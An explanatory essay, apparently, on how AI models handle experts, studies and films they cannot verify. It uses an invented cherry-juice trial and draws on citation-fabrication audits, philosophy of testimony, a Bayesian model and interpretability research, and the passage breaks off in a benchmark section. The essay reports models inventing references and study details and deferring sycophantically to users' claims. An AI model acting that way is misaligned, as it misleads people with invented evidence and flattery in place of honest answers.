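# How AI models should respond to experts, papers and documentaries they cannot verify

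## What is the problem when a user cites a source the model does not know?

When people ask AI chatbots questions, they often cite an authority, such as an expert they heard on a podcast, a study a friend mentioned, or a documentary they half remember. The language model behind the chatbot has to respond even if it has no record of that authority. Such an expert, paper or film is a cited source. It is an unverified source if the model cannot confirm its existence or its content from memory or with its tools.

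Suppose a user writes, "Dr Maren Oskvold's 2019 trial showed that tart cherry juice cures insomnia, and the documentary *The Sleepless Valley* covers it. How much should I drink?" Both names are invented for this example. Web searches for both, and a search for Oskvold in the medical database PubMed, turned up no such researcher or film. But nothing in the message shows that the names are invented, and many honest questions look just like it.

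### Existence, attribution and truth

The user asks only about a dose, but the question makes three kinds of assumption. It assumes that Dr Oskvold, her 2019 trial and a film of that name exist (existence), that the trial found what the user reports and the film covers it (attribution), and that tart cherry juice cures insomnia (truth).

The answers to these questions can occur in almost any combination. A real trial may have found something weaker than the user recalls, or the user may recall it perfectly and its finding may still be wrong. A claim attributed to an invented trial may also be partly true, which is roughly the situation here. Barforoush, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Tart Cherry on Sleep Quality and Sleep Disorders*, reviewed seven studies that gave people tart cherry products. Three reported significant improvements in measures such as how long people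 slept or how quickly they fell asleep, but doses, durations and participants differed so much that the reviewers call the evidence limited. VanderMark, Baniassadi and colleagues (2026), in *CherryZZZ*, the protocol for a new trial, describe two small pilot studies in older adults with insomnia. Two weeks of juice lengthened the participants' sleep but did not make them more satisfied with it. This evidence does not show that cherry juice is a cure, but it gives a model a good deal to tell someone who asks about the juice, even if the model does not know who Dr Oskvold is.

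### What the model has to go on

A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, and it stores what it retains in billions of numerical weights. It has no collection of documents in which to look up a name like Oskvold. Facts that recur in many places tend to be reproduced accurately. A paper that hardly anyone discussed may leave no trace, or a trace that blends with those of similar papers, and the model can then produce a fluent description of something that never existed. This is confabulation, in which the model presents invented details, such as a study's methods or an expert's career, as if it remembered them.

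*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) measured how often models fabricate references. Naser asked ten models, without a search tool, for scholarly references in four fields and checked 69,557 results against three databases. Depending on the model, between 11.4% and 56.8% matched no record well enough to count as real. Those rates are probably a little high, since eight of 75 "fabricated" references turned out to be genuine on a second check, and several of the models were small ones that newer systems have overtaken. When Naser gave the models the same topics without asking for references, 3,030 responses contained none, so the request itself seems to prompt the fabrication. Asking a model what an unfamiliar study found is much the same kind of request.

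A model's training data also contain little or nothing from after a certain date, called the training cutoff. Anthropic trained its model Claude Fable 5 on data up to January 2026, according to *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and released it on 9 June, according to *Claude Fable 5*. The model was therefore five months out of date at release, and the gap grows for as long as people use it. The thin record of recent work also shows up in Naser's results, where all ten models fabricated more when he asked for "recent" references than when he asked for "seminal" ones, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

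The prompt, meaning all the text the model receives before it answers, can fill some of the gap. It includes the user's message, any document the user pastes in, and the system prompt, a standing text that the developer puts before the conversation. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from Claude's system prompt about a suspension of access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. The events came after the cutoff, and the passage states that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". The notice is good evidence because Anthropic wrote it about its own products. The sentence about Dr Oskvold is also in the prompt, but it establishes only that the user wrote it and perhaps believes it. If the user had pasted in an authentic copy of the trial report, the model could have settled the attribution by comparing the claim with the report.

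"Authority" can mean the right to give a model instructions or a reason, strong or weak, to believe a claim. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a commentary on the company's document about how its models should behave, describes a "chain of command" that decides which instructions apply when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. This concerns the first kind of authority, whereas citing Dr Oskvold raises only the second. A user is entitled to ask for a film script in which Dr Oskvold turns out to be right, and the model can write it without accepting any claim about cherries. A pasted trial report may contain excellent evidence, but it has no authority to instruct the model. The first Model Spec made this distinction in 2024 with a rule that, by default, the model should treat instructions inside quoted text or attached files as information. The blogger Zvi quotes the rule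 with approval in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*.

Retrieval, which means fetching documents from the web or a database for the model to use in its answer, adds the most. A search may turn up Oskvold's university page or the abstract of her trial, and it can find material published after the training cutoff without any help from the user. An empty result is harder to interpret. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of AI answers in orthodontics, points out that databases such as PubMed and CrossRef do not index every legitimate source.

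### What an unrecognised source can turn out to be

From the model's side, a blank is a blank. Behind it there may be quite different things.

Dr Oskvold could be real but obscure, a clinician with three papers in a regional journal. Her film could have been released after the training cutoff. The source could be private or local, such as a talk at the user's hospital, an internal report or a documentary shown once on a regional station. Or the user could have misremembered it. Barforoush and colleagues describe a trial by Losso and colleagues in which adults over 50 drank cherry juice for two weeks and slept longer. Someone who read about that trial a few years ago might easily remember the wrong name, the wrong year and the word "cures". A search for "Oskvold" would then find nothing, even though the user is asking about a real study.

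Other sources do not exist. The user may have invented Dr Oskvold as a joke, to test the model, or to push it towards an answer. Someone else may have invented her as a hoax, as happened with bixonimania, a disease that someone made up and put online to see whether AI models would repeat it. Or another AI may have made her up, and the user is citing her in good faith.

Archivists already deal with both real and invented references. The International Committee of the Red Cross runs large historical archives, and its *Important notice* lists several reasons why a cited document may not be found: the citation is incomplete, another institution holds the document, or, "increasingly", an AI system invented it.

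### References that an AI made up

Maxim Topaz leads a team at Columbia University's School of Nursing that develops AI for healthcare. According to Bove (2026) in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, he came to the subject after an AI tool he used to polish his own manuscript added a fabricated reference. He found out only when the journal queried it.

Topaz and his colleagues then audited the biomedical literature and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026 as a research letter, "Fabricated citations: an audit across 2.5 million biomedical papers". The papers dated from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 and came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical articles. When a reference included an identifier, such as a PubMed number, the team's software compared the reference with the record for that identifier. If the two disagreed and a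 series of filters did not explain the mismatch, the software searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a title as fabricated if it appeared in none of them.

Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that a team checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those papers. According to *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. The system that flagged the references had a precision of 91%, so roughly one flagged reference in eleven may be genuine.

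This is still rare per reference, at about one in 24,000 over the whole period. The audit probably missed many, though, because it could check only references with an identifier. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much higher rate with a different method in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They looked up the titles of 111 million references from four archives, treated the share with no match before ChatGPT's release as ordinary error, and counted only the excess over that share. In PubMed Central, the excess had reached 0.27% of references by August 2025, or about one in 370. Across the four archives, they estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025.

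Neither study can show who or what invented a particular reference. Badalova and Mayr (2026), who compare the two studies in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, stress this limit and note that some of the *Lancet* cases may come from deliberate manipulation or from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. But the distribution looks more like accident than fraud, since 2,564 of the 2,810 papers had only one or two fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern, which they attribute to authors accepting a batch of AI suggestions, most of them real, without checking each one.

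Invented references are also hard to spot. CIDRAP describes a 2025 paper on urinary surgery in which 60% of the 30 references were fabricated. Each fabricated reference fitted the paper's narrow topic and was credited to real urologists, so recognising a surgeon's name doesn't show that the paper exists. Peer review removes few of these references. When Zhao and colleagues followed preprints from the biology archive bioRxiv into journals, 85.3% of the invented references were still there in the published versions. Even a careful user who copies a citation from a peer-reviewed article may therefore give the model a study that nobody carried out.

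All of these are counts of published papers, so they do not measure what share of the citations in chatbot conversations have the same origin. Librarians have closer evidence. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* reports that the Library of Virginia estimates ChatGPT generated 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, some of them with invented citations. 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books* describes library users asking for non-existent titles by real authors after a freelancer's AI-generated summer reading list ran in special editions of two American newspapers. Those users could have found the titles in the newspapers without using a chatbot themselves.

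### Four bad replies

False agreement is accepting the claim, or confirming that the source supports it, without grounds. A model might reply that Dr Oskvold's findings are well established and recommend two glasses a day. One cause is sycophancy, giving a user's stated view more weight than the evidence for it warrants. Another is source deference, adopting an answer because somebody has attributed it to an outside authority. Both differ from warranted updating, where the model changes its answer because the evidence available at the time justifies the change. If the user had pasted in a sound trial with a large effect, the model would have been right to move towards the user's view.

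A model that confabulates goes further and makes up details such as the number of patients, the Norwegian clinic and the director of the film. The user then has what looks like independent confirmation, along with new details to repeat elsewhere. Models can abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that they do not know instead of guessing, but they don't do it reliably. The ICRC therefore overstates the problem when it attributes confabulation to systems that "always produce an answer" and cannot indicate that no information exists.

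False doubt is the opposite mistake: treating a real source as invented, or a true claim as false, because the source is unfamiliar or the citation is faulty. If a model without a search tool said that Dr Oskvold does not exist, it would happen to be right, but it would have the same grounds for saying so about a real clinician with three papers. A model can also extend its doubt from the source to the claim. It might correctly reject the trial but then add that cherry juice has no effect on sleep, which also goes beyond the evidence.

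The last bad reply is an evasion, in which the model says that it cannot verify the source, suggests seeing a doctor, and stops. This may all be accurate, and a model with no memory of the source and no search tool is right not to say whether it exists. But the user wanted to know whether to drink cherry juice, and how much, and the reply answers neither question. The published trials are relevant to both, whether or not Dr Oskvold exists, and the participants in Losso's drank 240 ml twice a day.

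## How much should an unknown expert's word count?

The user is reporting Dr Oskvold's finding secondhand, so the reader has to judge both the user, who says that a trial found something, and the researcher, whom nobody in the conversation can question. Philosophers call a person's say-so "testimony", and they have argued since the eighteenth century about what entitles anyone to believe it. They had human listeners in mind, but a language model with no record of Oskvold is in much the same position as a layperson who has never heard of her.

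### Does testimony need support?

David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), held that people trust witnesses only because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. If people had poor memories and felt no shame at being caught in a lie, nobody would have reason to believe them. Trust should therefore depend on the circumstances. Hume thought listeners should be suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have a stake in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much insistence.

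The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls Hume's modern followers reductionists. They hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't themselves rest on testimony. Otherwise, they argue, it would be fine to believe any blogger one had no particular reason to doubt. Some reductionists require evidence that testimony in general is reliable, which is hard to get because checking one person's word usually means taking another's. Others require only evidence that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. That is easier to find, but the requirement still seems to rule out some sensible beliefs, such as when a traveller in a new country believes a stranger's directions to a hotel while knowing almost nothing about the stranger.

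Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid took the other side, arguing that people have a right to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason to think it false or the speaker unreliable. Philosophers call such a reason a defeater. Reid compared testimony to eyesight, which people also trust without first proving that it works. He thought nature, or God, had disposed humans to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to have some sense of when to stop believing. Critics reply that this view justifies too many beliefs. In an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, aliens drop a notebook containing what looks like an account in English of tigers eating some of their friends. The finder has no reason either to doubt the account or to believe it.

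The Dr Oskvold case doesn't require a choice between the two sides. Like the directions to the hotel, the user's claim to have heard of such a trial is an ordinary thing to say, and most people who say it are sincere. But the user may have heard of it from a podcast, a friend or a chatbot, and a right to believe the user doesn't obviously extend to everyone who passed the claim along. Evidence about the speaker can also outweigh any default. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a stranger in the street who states a difficult mathematical proposition. Reid's followers and Hume's can agree that it matters a great deal whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old child.

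### Deferring to someone who knows better

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having seen the evidence. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) asked how such a belief can be rational. He answered that it is enough for a layperson to have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, even if the layperson could never understand the expert's. He also concluded that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself, which he knew many philosophers would dislike. A patient who reads up on his symptoms and diagnoses himself gains some independence, but his diagnosis is probably worse than his doctor's.

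Hardwig denied that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are evidence for the expert's claim, arguing that the case for the claim is no stronger after the layperson finds out that the expert has evidence. Rebus Community's textbook *Social Epistemology* sets out an opposing principle: evidence that somebody has evidence for a claim is itself some evidence for the claim. The probability calculations below follow the textbook's principle. On either view, the chain of testimony has to end with someone who did the research, and Hardwig adds that if a layperson has no way to find out who the experts are, "rational deference becomes impossible". A hearer who can't verify a source is close to that situation. They can't defer to Dr Oskvold, but they have also learned nothing against cherry juice.

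Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that when a hearer knows an expert is genuine, the expert's belief should replace the hearer's own reasons. She calls this preemption and takes the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. If a doctor is right more often than her patient, a patient who overrules her whenever his own reasons seem strong will usually be right less often than one who follows her. Lackey objects that a person who has put his own reasons aside has no way to notice when an authority is badly wrong. She prefers to treat an expert as an adviser, whose word is evidence, often strong evidence, to be weighed with the rest. Zagzebski can reply that an outrageous claim is a reason to stop regarding the speaker as an authority. But it is hard to see how the hearer would recognise the claim as outrageous without consulting the reasons that preemption sets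 aside.

Lackey seems to be right, at least when the expert's standing is in any doubt. The dispute hardly matters for an unknown expert, because preemption starts only once the hearer has grounds for treating someone as an authority, and a name in a message doesn't provide any.

### What a layperson can check

Goldman's paper is about a layperson who has to choose between two experts who disagree, and it lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

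- **The experts' arguments.** A layperson can rarely judge the technical premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman warns that a well-coached speaker can look better informed than she is.
- **Agreement from other experts.**
- **Appraisals by people who can judge expertise**, which include degrees and professional accreditation.
- **Interests and biases.** Goldman cites an analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies.
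- **Track records**, which he thinks may be the best evidence of all. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse in a given town a century ahead, but on the day anyone in the street can see whether the prediction was right.

All five depend on being able to find the expert. A user may well add that Oskvold is a leading sleep researcher with no ties to the juice industry, but this has the same source as the claim about her trial, and if somebody made her up, they made up her credentials too.

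Agreement also counts for less when the experts are not independent, as Goldman shows with a short calculation. Suppose expert X believes a claim and expert Y agrees. Y's agreement strengthens the case by a ratio, the chance that Y would agree with X if the claim were true divided by the chance that Y would agree if it were false. A guru's follower agrees with the guru either way, so the ratio is 1 and the follower adds nothing. Someone who agrees with X only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same for true and false claims. Y's agreement helps only if Y had some chance of catching X's mistake, for instance by running a separate experiment. Similarly, if twenty later papers copy an invented reference, they add no evidence that it is real.

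Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, is less interested in whom to trust than in what to ask. He treats the appeal to an expert as a standard form of argument. Its premises are that a certain source is an expert in the field to which a claim belongs, and that this source asserts the claim. Its conclusion is that the claim is true. Walton regards the argument as defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable to accept the conclusion for now and to give it up if something turns up against it. Six questions test it:

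- How credible is the source as an expert?
- Is the claim in the source's own field?
- What exactly did the source assert?
- Is the source personally reliable?
- Do other experts agree?
- Does the assertion rest on evidence?

The expert's existence is part of the first premise, not the subject of any of these questions. Walton says one of the most common faults in everyday appeals to experts is that nobody can track the expert down. Attribution comes under the third question. In a scheme Walton developed with a colleague, Thomas Gordon, the person who made the argument must answer some of the questions as soon as somebody asks them, while others need no answer until the doubter brings evidence. It seems fair to put existence and attribution in the first group, since both are premises of the argument. On that reading, someone who asks where the Oskvold trial was published does not first have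 to show that it is missing.

### The arithmetic of a doubtful citation

Walton's questions help to find the weak point in an appeal to an expert, but they don't give a number for how much the claim's probability should rise if a weak point remains. Several philosophers and psychologists have used Bayes' rule for this, which describes how evidence should change a probability.

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, describe a model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in which the hearer does not know whether a source is reliable. A reliable source reports the truth, while an unreliable one answers at random. When the hearer receives a report, they revise their beliefs about both the claim and the source. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, extended the approach to Walton's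 form of argument from expert opinion, representing the expert's expertise and trustworthiness separately. In their two experiments, the model broadly predicted how convincing people found such arguments.

A small change adapts the idea to a citation that may be unsound. Let H be the claim and R the event that the user cites an expert in support of it. R can come about in two ways. With probability q the citation is sound, meaning that the expert is real and the user reports her accurately. The user can then cite her for H only if she asserts it, which she does with probability a if H is true and b if H is false. With probability 1 − q the citation is unsound, because somebody invented it or garbled it. An unsound citation supports H with probability r, and since it has no connection with the facts, r is the same whether H is true or false. Adding up the two routes gives

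P(R|H) = q·a + (1 − q)·r

P(R|not H) = q·b + (1 − q)·r

Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds on H by the first of these divided by the second. If a is 1, b is 0 and r is one half, this is Bovens and Hartmann's model with the coin toss.

If a = 0.8, b = 0.1, r = 0.5 and q = 0.5, the expert is good but fallible, and the citation is as likely to be unsound as sound. Then P(R|H) is 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65, and P(R|not H) is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30. The citation multiplies the odds of H by about 2.2, whereas a citation known to be sound would multiply them by 8.

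Two claims Dr Oskvold might have made show how this works. The claim that tart cherry juice cures insomnia is unlikely, so its prior probability (its probability before the citation) is low, say 0.02. The citation raises it only to about 0.04. The claim that the juice helps some adults sleep a little longer is much more plausible, because trials report such an effect, so its prior is higher, say 0.6. The same citation raises it to about 0.76.

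The two claims also have very different effects on the chance that the citation is sound. If p is the prior probability of the claim, a sound citation would support it with probability p·a + (1 − p)·b. For the cure this is only 0.114, because real experts seldom assert false things and the cure is very probably false. An unsound citation would support it with probability 0.5. If the citation was equally likely to be sound or unsound beforehand, we multiply each figure by 0.5 to get 0.057 and 0.25. The chance that the citation is sound therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.057/0.307, or about 0.19. For the modest claim the corresponding figures are 0.26 and 0.25, so the chance barely changes, to about 0.51. With these numbers, a claim makes its citation more likely to be sound only if the claim's prior is above about 0.57.

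An implausible claim therefore discredits the source cited for it. Hume made this point without algebra, quoting a Roman saying about a story too incredible to believe even from Cato, who was known for his honesty. But he also mentions an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thinks the prince reasoned correctly from what he had seen, yet the reports were true. The formula will likewise discredit an honest witness if the prior is badly off because the hearer's experience is narrow or out of date.

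Collins and colleagues tested whether people revise their trust in a speaker based on what the speaker says. In one version, Michael, described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, says that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. In the first experiment on this question, with 131 people, unexpected claims like that one lowered the speaker's reliability by an average of 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10. In a repeat with 79 people, the drop was only 0.2, too small to distinguish from no effect. Expected claims raised reliability by about half a point both times. So people seem to judge speakers by what they say, but the evidence that unexpected claims lower trust in the speaker is mixed.

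### What an invented citation shows

Suppose the hearer learns that Dr Oskvold does not exist. Only the unsound route remains, and it was equally likely to produce a citation for H whether H was true or false, so the likelihood ratio is r divided by r, which is 1. The probability of the modest claim about sleep falls from 0.76 to 0.6, and that of the cure falls from 0.04 to 0.02, which is where they stood before anyone mentioned Oskvold.

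Walton draws the same distinction using terms from the philosopher John Pollock. A rebutter is a reason to think that a conclusion is false. An undercutter weakens only the link between the conclusion and the reason given for it. In Pollock's example, an object looks red, and then the observer learns that a red light is shining on it. The observer can no longer conclude from its appearance that it is red, but it may still be red. The discovery that a citation is invented is an undercutter. It is not evidence that the claim is false, so treating it as a rebutter is a form of false doubt.

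An unsound citation should lower confidence in a claim if it is more likely to turn up for a false claim than for a true one, usually because someone with better support would have cited it. If a company spends a year defending its product and the only study it can produce turns out not to exist, we may suspect it had nothing better. If such a citation is half as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, a claim that started at a probability of 0.6 falls to about 0.43. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, give a Bayesian account of a closely related case. A reference letter that praises only a candidate's punctuality hurts the candidate, because a referee with something better to say would normally have said it.

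This reasoning works only if the person would have looked for good evidence and found it if it existed. The company's lawyers probably would have, but someone who half remembers a podcast would have cited Dr Oskvold even if the medical literature contained ten better trials.

Hearing a claim from an unreliable speaker seems to make people believe it less. In experiments by Collins and colleagues, it lowered belief by 0.7 points on a ten-point scale in one sample and by 1.7 in another. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model of testimony allows for this by including "anti-reliable" sources, whose word is evidence for the opposite. A used-car dealer who recommends one car over another might be an example, because he has a motive to steer buyers towards the worse car. Someone who misremembers a name has no such motive, and neither does an AI system that makes up a reference, which it may do even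 when the claim is true.

### How far to trust the formula

The result depends heavily on q, and nobody has measured q for the citations that people bring to chatbots. Invented references are still rare in published medical papers, which suggests a high value for a citation copied from a journal, though the user may still misreport what the paper found. Naser's fabrication rates suggest a lower value for a citation that came from a chatbot. With a, b and r as before, the range looks like this:

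| Chance that the citation is sound (q) | Claim that starts at 0.02 | Claim that starts at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.92 |

The value of q has to come from facts about the citation, such as where the user found it, and not from how odd the claim sounds. The prior already accounts for the oddness, so lowering q because of it counts the same thing twice.

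The values of a and b, which describe the expert, matter less than one might expect. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' and that experts share most of the novices' biases. If he is right about a given field, a and b are close together and even a sound citation is weak evidence. Walton thinks Mizrahi goes too far, because Mizrahi reduces the argument to "an expert says so" and leaves out the other premises a careful listener would check. But even if an expert asserted every truth in her field and no falsehoods, so that a is 1 and b is 0, citing her would only triple the odds with q and r at one half, and the probability that the cure for insomnia works would stay below 0.06. Calling Dr Oskvold a Nobel laureate would therefore help very little, because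 the doubt is about whether she said it, and her supposed eminence has no bearing on that. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, argue more generally that the strength of an argument's content and the reliability of its source multiply, so a weakness in one limits what the other can contribute.

The formula also makes the simplifying assumption that a citation is equally likely to be sound whether the claim is true or false. But if an effect is real and people have studied it, there are real papers to cite. Suppose the citation has a 0.6 chance of being sound if the claim is true, and a 0.4 chance if it is false. Discovering that the citation is invented then lowers the claim's probability from 0.6 to 0.5. Garbled citations can have the opposite effect. A user who says "Oskvold" but is remembering the trial by Losso and colleagues has given a citation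 that the formula counts as unsound, even though there is real evidence behind it for the modest claim. If the hearer's 0.6 already takes that trial into account, though, the garbled citation adds no further evidence.

Someone who wants to win an argument is unlikely to misremember a study as refuting them, so an unsound citation is more likely to support their claim than to oppose it, and r should be above 0.5. If r is 1, the probability of the modest claim rises only to 0.71, and the probability that the citation is sound drops from 0.5 to 0.34, even though the claim is plausible.

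Motivated citation also weakens the evidence from sources that are real and accurately quoted. The values for a and b assume a single expert whom the user came across by chance. Suppose the user checked ten experts, each judging independently, and cited one who agreed. If the claim is true, at least one of the ten will almost certainly endorse it. If it is false, the chance that at least one endorses it anyway is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The citation then multiplies the odds by about 1.5 instead of 8. The hearer usually can't tell how many experts the user passed over.

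## Can a model tell an unfamiliar source from an invented one?

The chance that a citation is sound, q in the formula above, depends partly on whether the source exists. A model without a search tool has to judge that from what it learned in training. Models have an internal signal for whether a name is familiar, but it often doesn't affect the reply, and it indicates what the model remembers more reliably than what exists.

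### How a model comes to invent a study

Suppose the user's next question about Dr Oskvold is "What did her study find?" A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is a likely continuation of the text so far. The question presupposes a study, and a description of findings usually follows such a question, so one is a likely continuation here even if the model has no record of the study.

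The model can easily fill in typical details, because small trials of food supplements resemble each other. They tend to have a few dozen adults, a placebo drink and a sleep questionnaire. Researchers at Anthropic gave a simple example of this kind of guessing in 2025. Without the formatting that marks a text as a chat, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The model didn't know the name, but a sentence like that normally ends with a sport.

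Developers train chatbots not to guess like this. When the researchers put the question in chat format, the same model replied with an apology and said it could find no definite record of a sports figure with that name. So something in the trained model can stop the guess. If that mechanism is too weak, or something else overrides it, the reply opens with words like "Dr Oskvold's trial found", and the rest has to treat the trial as real too. Training that rewards guessing probably makes such openings more common.

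### The signal for a familiar name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues first reported in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) that models have internal directions for known and unknown names. They had Google's small Gemma 2 models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs drawn from the public database Wikidata, such as who directed a film. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

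The team then examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, at the last token of each name. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Across all four types of entity, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activated the main feature for known names, while "Turquoise Submarine" activated the one for unknown names.

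Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space, so the team could steer the model by adding a multiple of that direction while it answered. When they added the "unknown" direction, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent details. Without steering, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it made up details about him when the team added the "known" direction.

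The directions also affected how Gemma retrieves facts associated with a name, which it normally does through certain components called attention heads. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced these heads' attention to the name, and adding the "known" direction increased it.

"Unknown" here means that Gemma couldn't recall the facts, not that the entity was invented. The known and unknown entities both came from Wikidata. Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, and these tended to activate the features for unknown names too. A real documentary released last month would probably do the same.

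The Anthropic researchers traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found features that push the model towards replying that it can't answer, and these appear to be active by default in any chat. An unfamiliar name strengthens them. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress them, and the model answers "Basketball". Nothing suppresses them for Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

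This arrangement fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. The features for known names were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. It also declined to name a paper by a less famous researcher, without any intervention.

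A model may therefore be more likely to confabulate when a citation credits a nonexistent study to a well-known scientist than when every name is unfamiliar. The fabricated urology references similarly credited real urologists.

Other models can also register a name as familiar without reliably answering questions about the person. Brzezinka (2026) studied four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model, in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* Simple measures of the models' activations separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest version. Yet under strict grading, the smallest version gave consistently correct answers for none of 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for only 19.

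### Why the signal may not reach the reply

The Bielik models almost never refused to answer or hedged. Brzezinka collected 2,520 of their answers about athletes, a third of whom were famous, a third obscure and a third invented. An audit of these answers found two refusals and one hedged reply.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 2 2B. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones without error. But the model declined only 40% of questions about things with obviously invented names, such as the country of Karvistan, and 13% of questions about subtler inventions, such as the Treaty of Valmora. There were only 30 questions of each kind, so these percentages are rough.

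The direction that best detected an invented name was nearly perpendicular to the one that produced refusals, so a strong signal along the first did little to cause a refusal. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 1B had nearly the same geometry and declined every question about an invented thing. Galeone and colleagues partly repaired Gemma by adding a direction that lay between the detection and refusal directions. Its refusal rate on the subtler inventions rose from 13% to 60%, but it also mistakenly refused one of 55 questions about real things.

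It is also unclear how much the features that Ferrando and colleagues found contribute to ordinary replies. Steering pushes a feature far above its values on normal text, so a model may respond in ways that have little to do with how it usually works. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) reproduced the original effect: steering raised abstention on questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. They then set the feature for unknown names, at the name itself, to a value near the top of its normal range. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Setting the feature at the same place to the much higher value that steering produces raised abstention by 12 points.

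Familiarity probably still matters, but not through that one feature. Che and Li also tested broader directions, which they calculated from the average difference between activations on known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, they gave questions about known names the values along these directions from questions about unknown names, which reproduced 89% of the usual difference in abstention. The reverse swap removed only 7% of it. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 27% and 61%. The information seems to pass through several pathways, which differ between models and which nobody has fully traced. The Anthropic account calls for similar caution because those researchers also had to use strong interventions to get interesting effects.

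Instead of answering in full or refusing, a model could give a vaguer answer, such as calling Oskvold "a sleep researcher" rather than "a neurologist in Bergen". *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports that probes can predict both whether the name is known and how specific the model's answer will be. In principle, developers could use both signals to keep answers general when the name is unfamiliar.

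### PhantomBench

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, measured the behaviour itself on a much larger scale. Their benchmark contains 62,411 non-existent items: 36,901 terms and 25,510 named entities such as festivals, conferences, elections and creative works.

The researchers invented terms by taking real ones from medicine, science or law and replacing half the words in each. Some replacements were blends of two existing words. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". They invented entities by joining a common pattern, such as "Methods in", to a more distinctive phrase from the same category. One result was a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human".

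The researchers then searched for each candidate in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents with more than 2.6 trillion tokens, and discarded it if it appeared in any of four capitalisations. This removed 31,001 of 109,573 candidates. They also removed some candidates when too many followed the same pattern. Something missing from Dolma may still exist, especially as the collection stops in 2023. A web search flagged 4.6% of a sample of 2,260 candidates as existing, but excluding these barely changed the results.

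Some questions asked whether the item exists. Others assumed it does and asked what it means, when it appeared or where it comes from. For some terms, questions also covered the word's origin, its uses and its relation to other concepts. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that do not abstain. A reply counts as abstaining if it expresses uncertainty, corrects the question, asks for context or answers a revised question. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether replies abstained, and on 120 sample replies it agreed with four human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

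Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, six of them on the whole benchmark and the others on smaller subsets. Across the six, the hallucination rate was 16.2% when the question was whether the item exists and 33.4% when it was what the item means. Gemma 3 12B did worst, at 86.7% on questions about meaning. The gap was larger in some of the models tested on the subsets:

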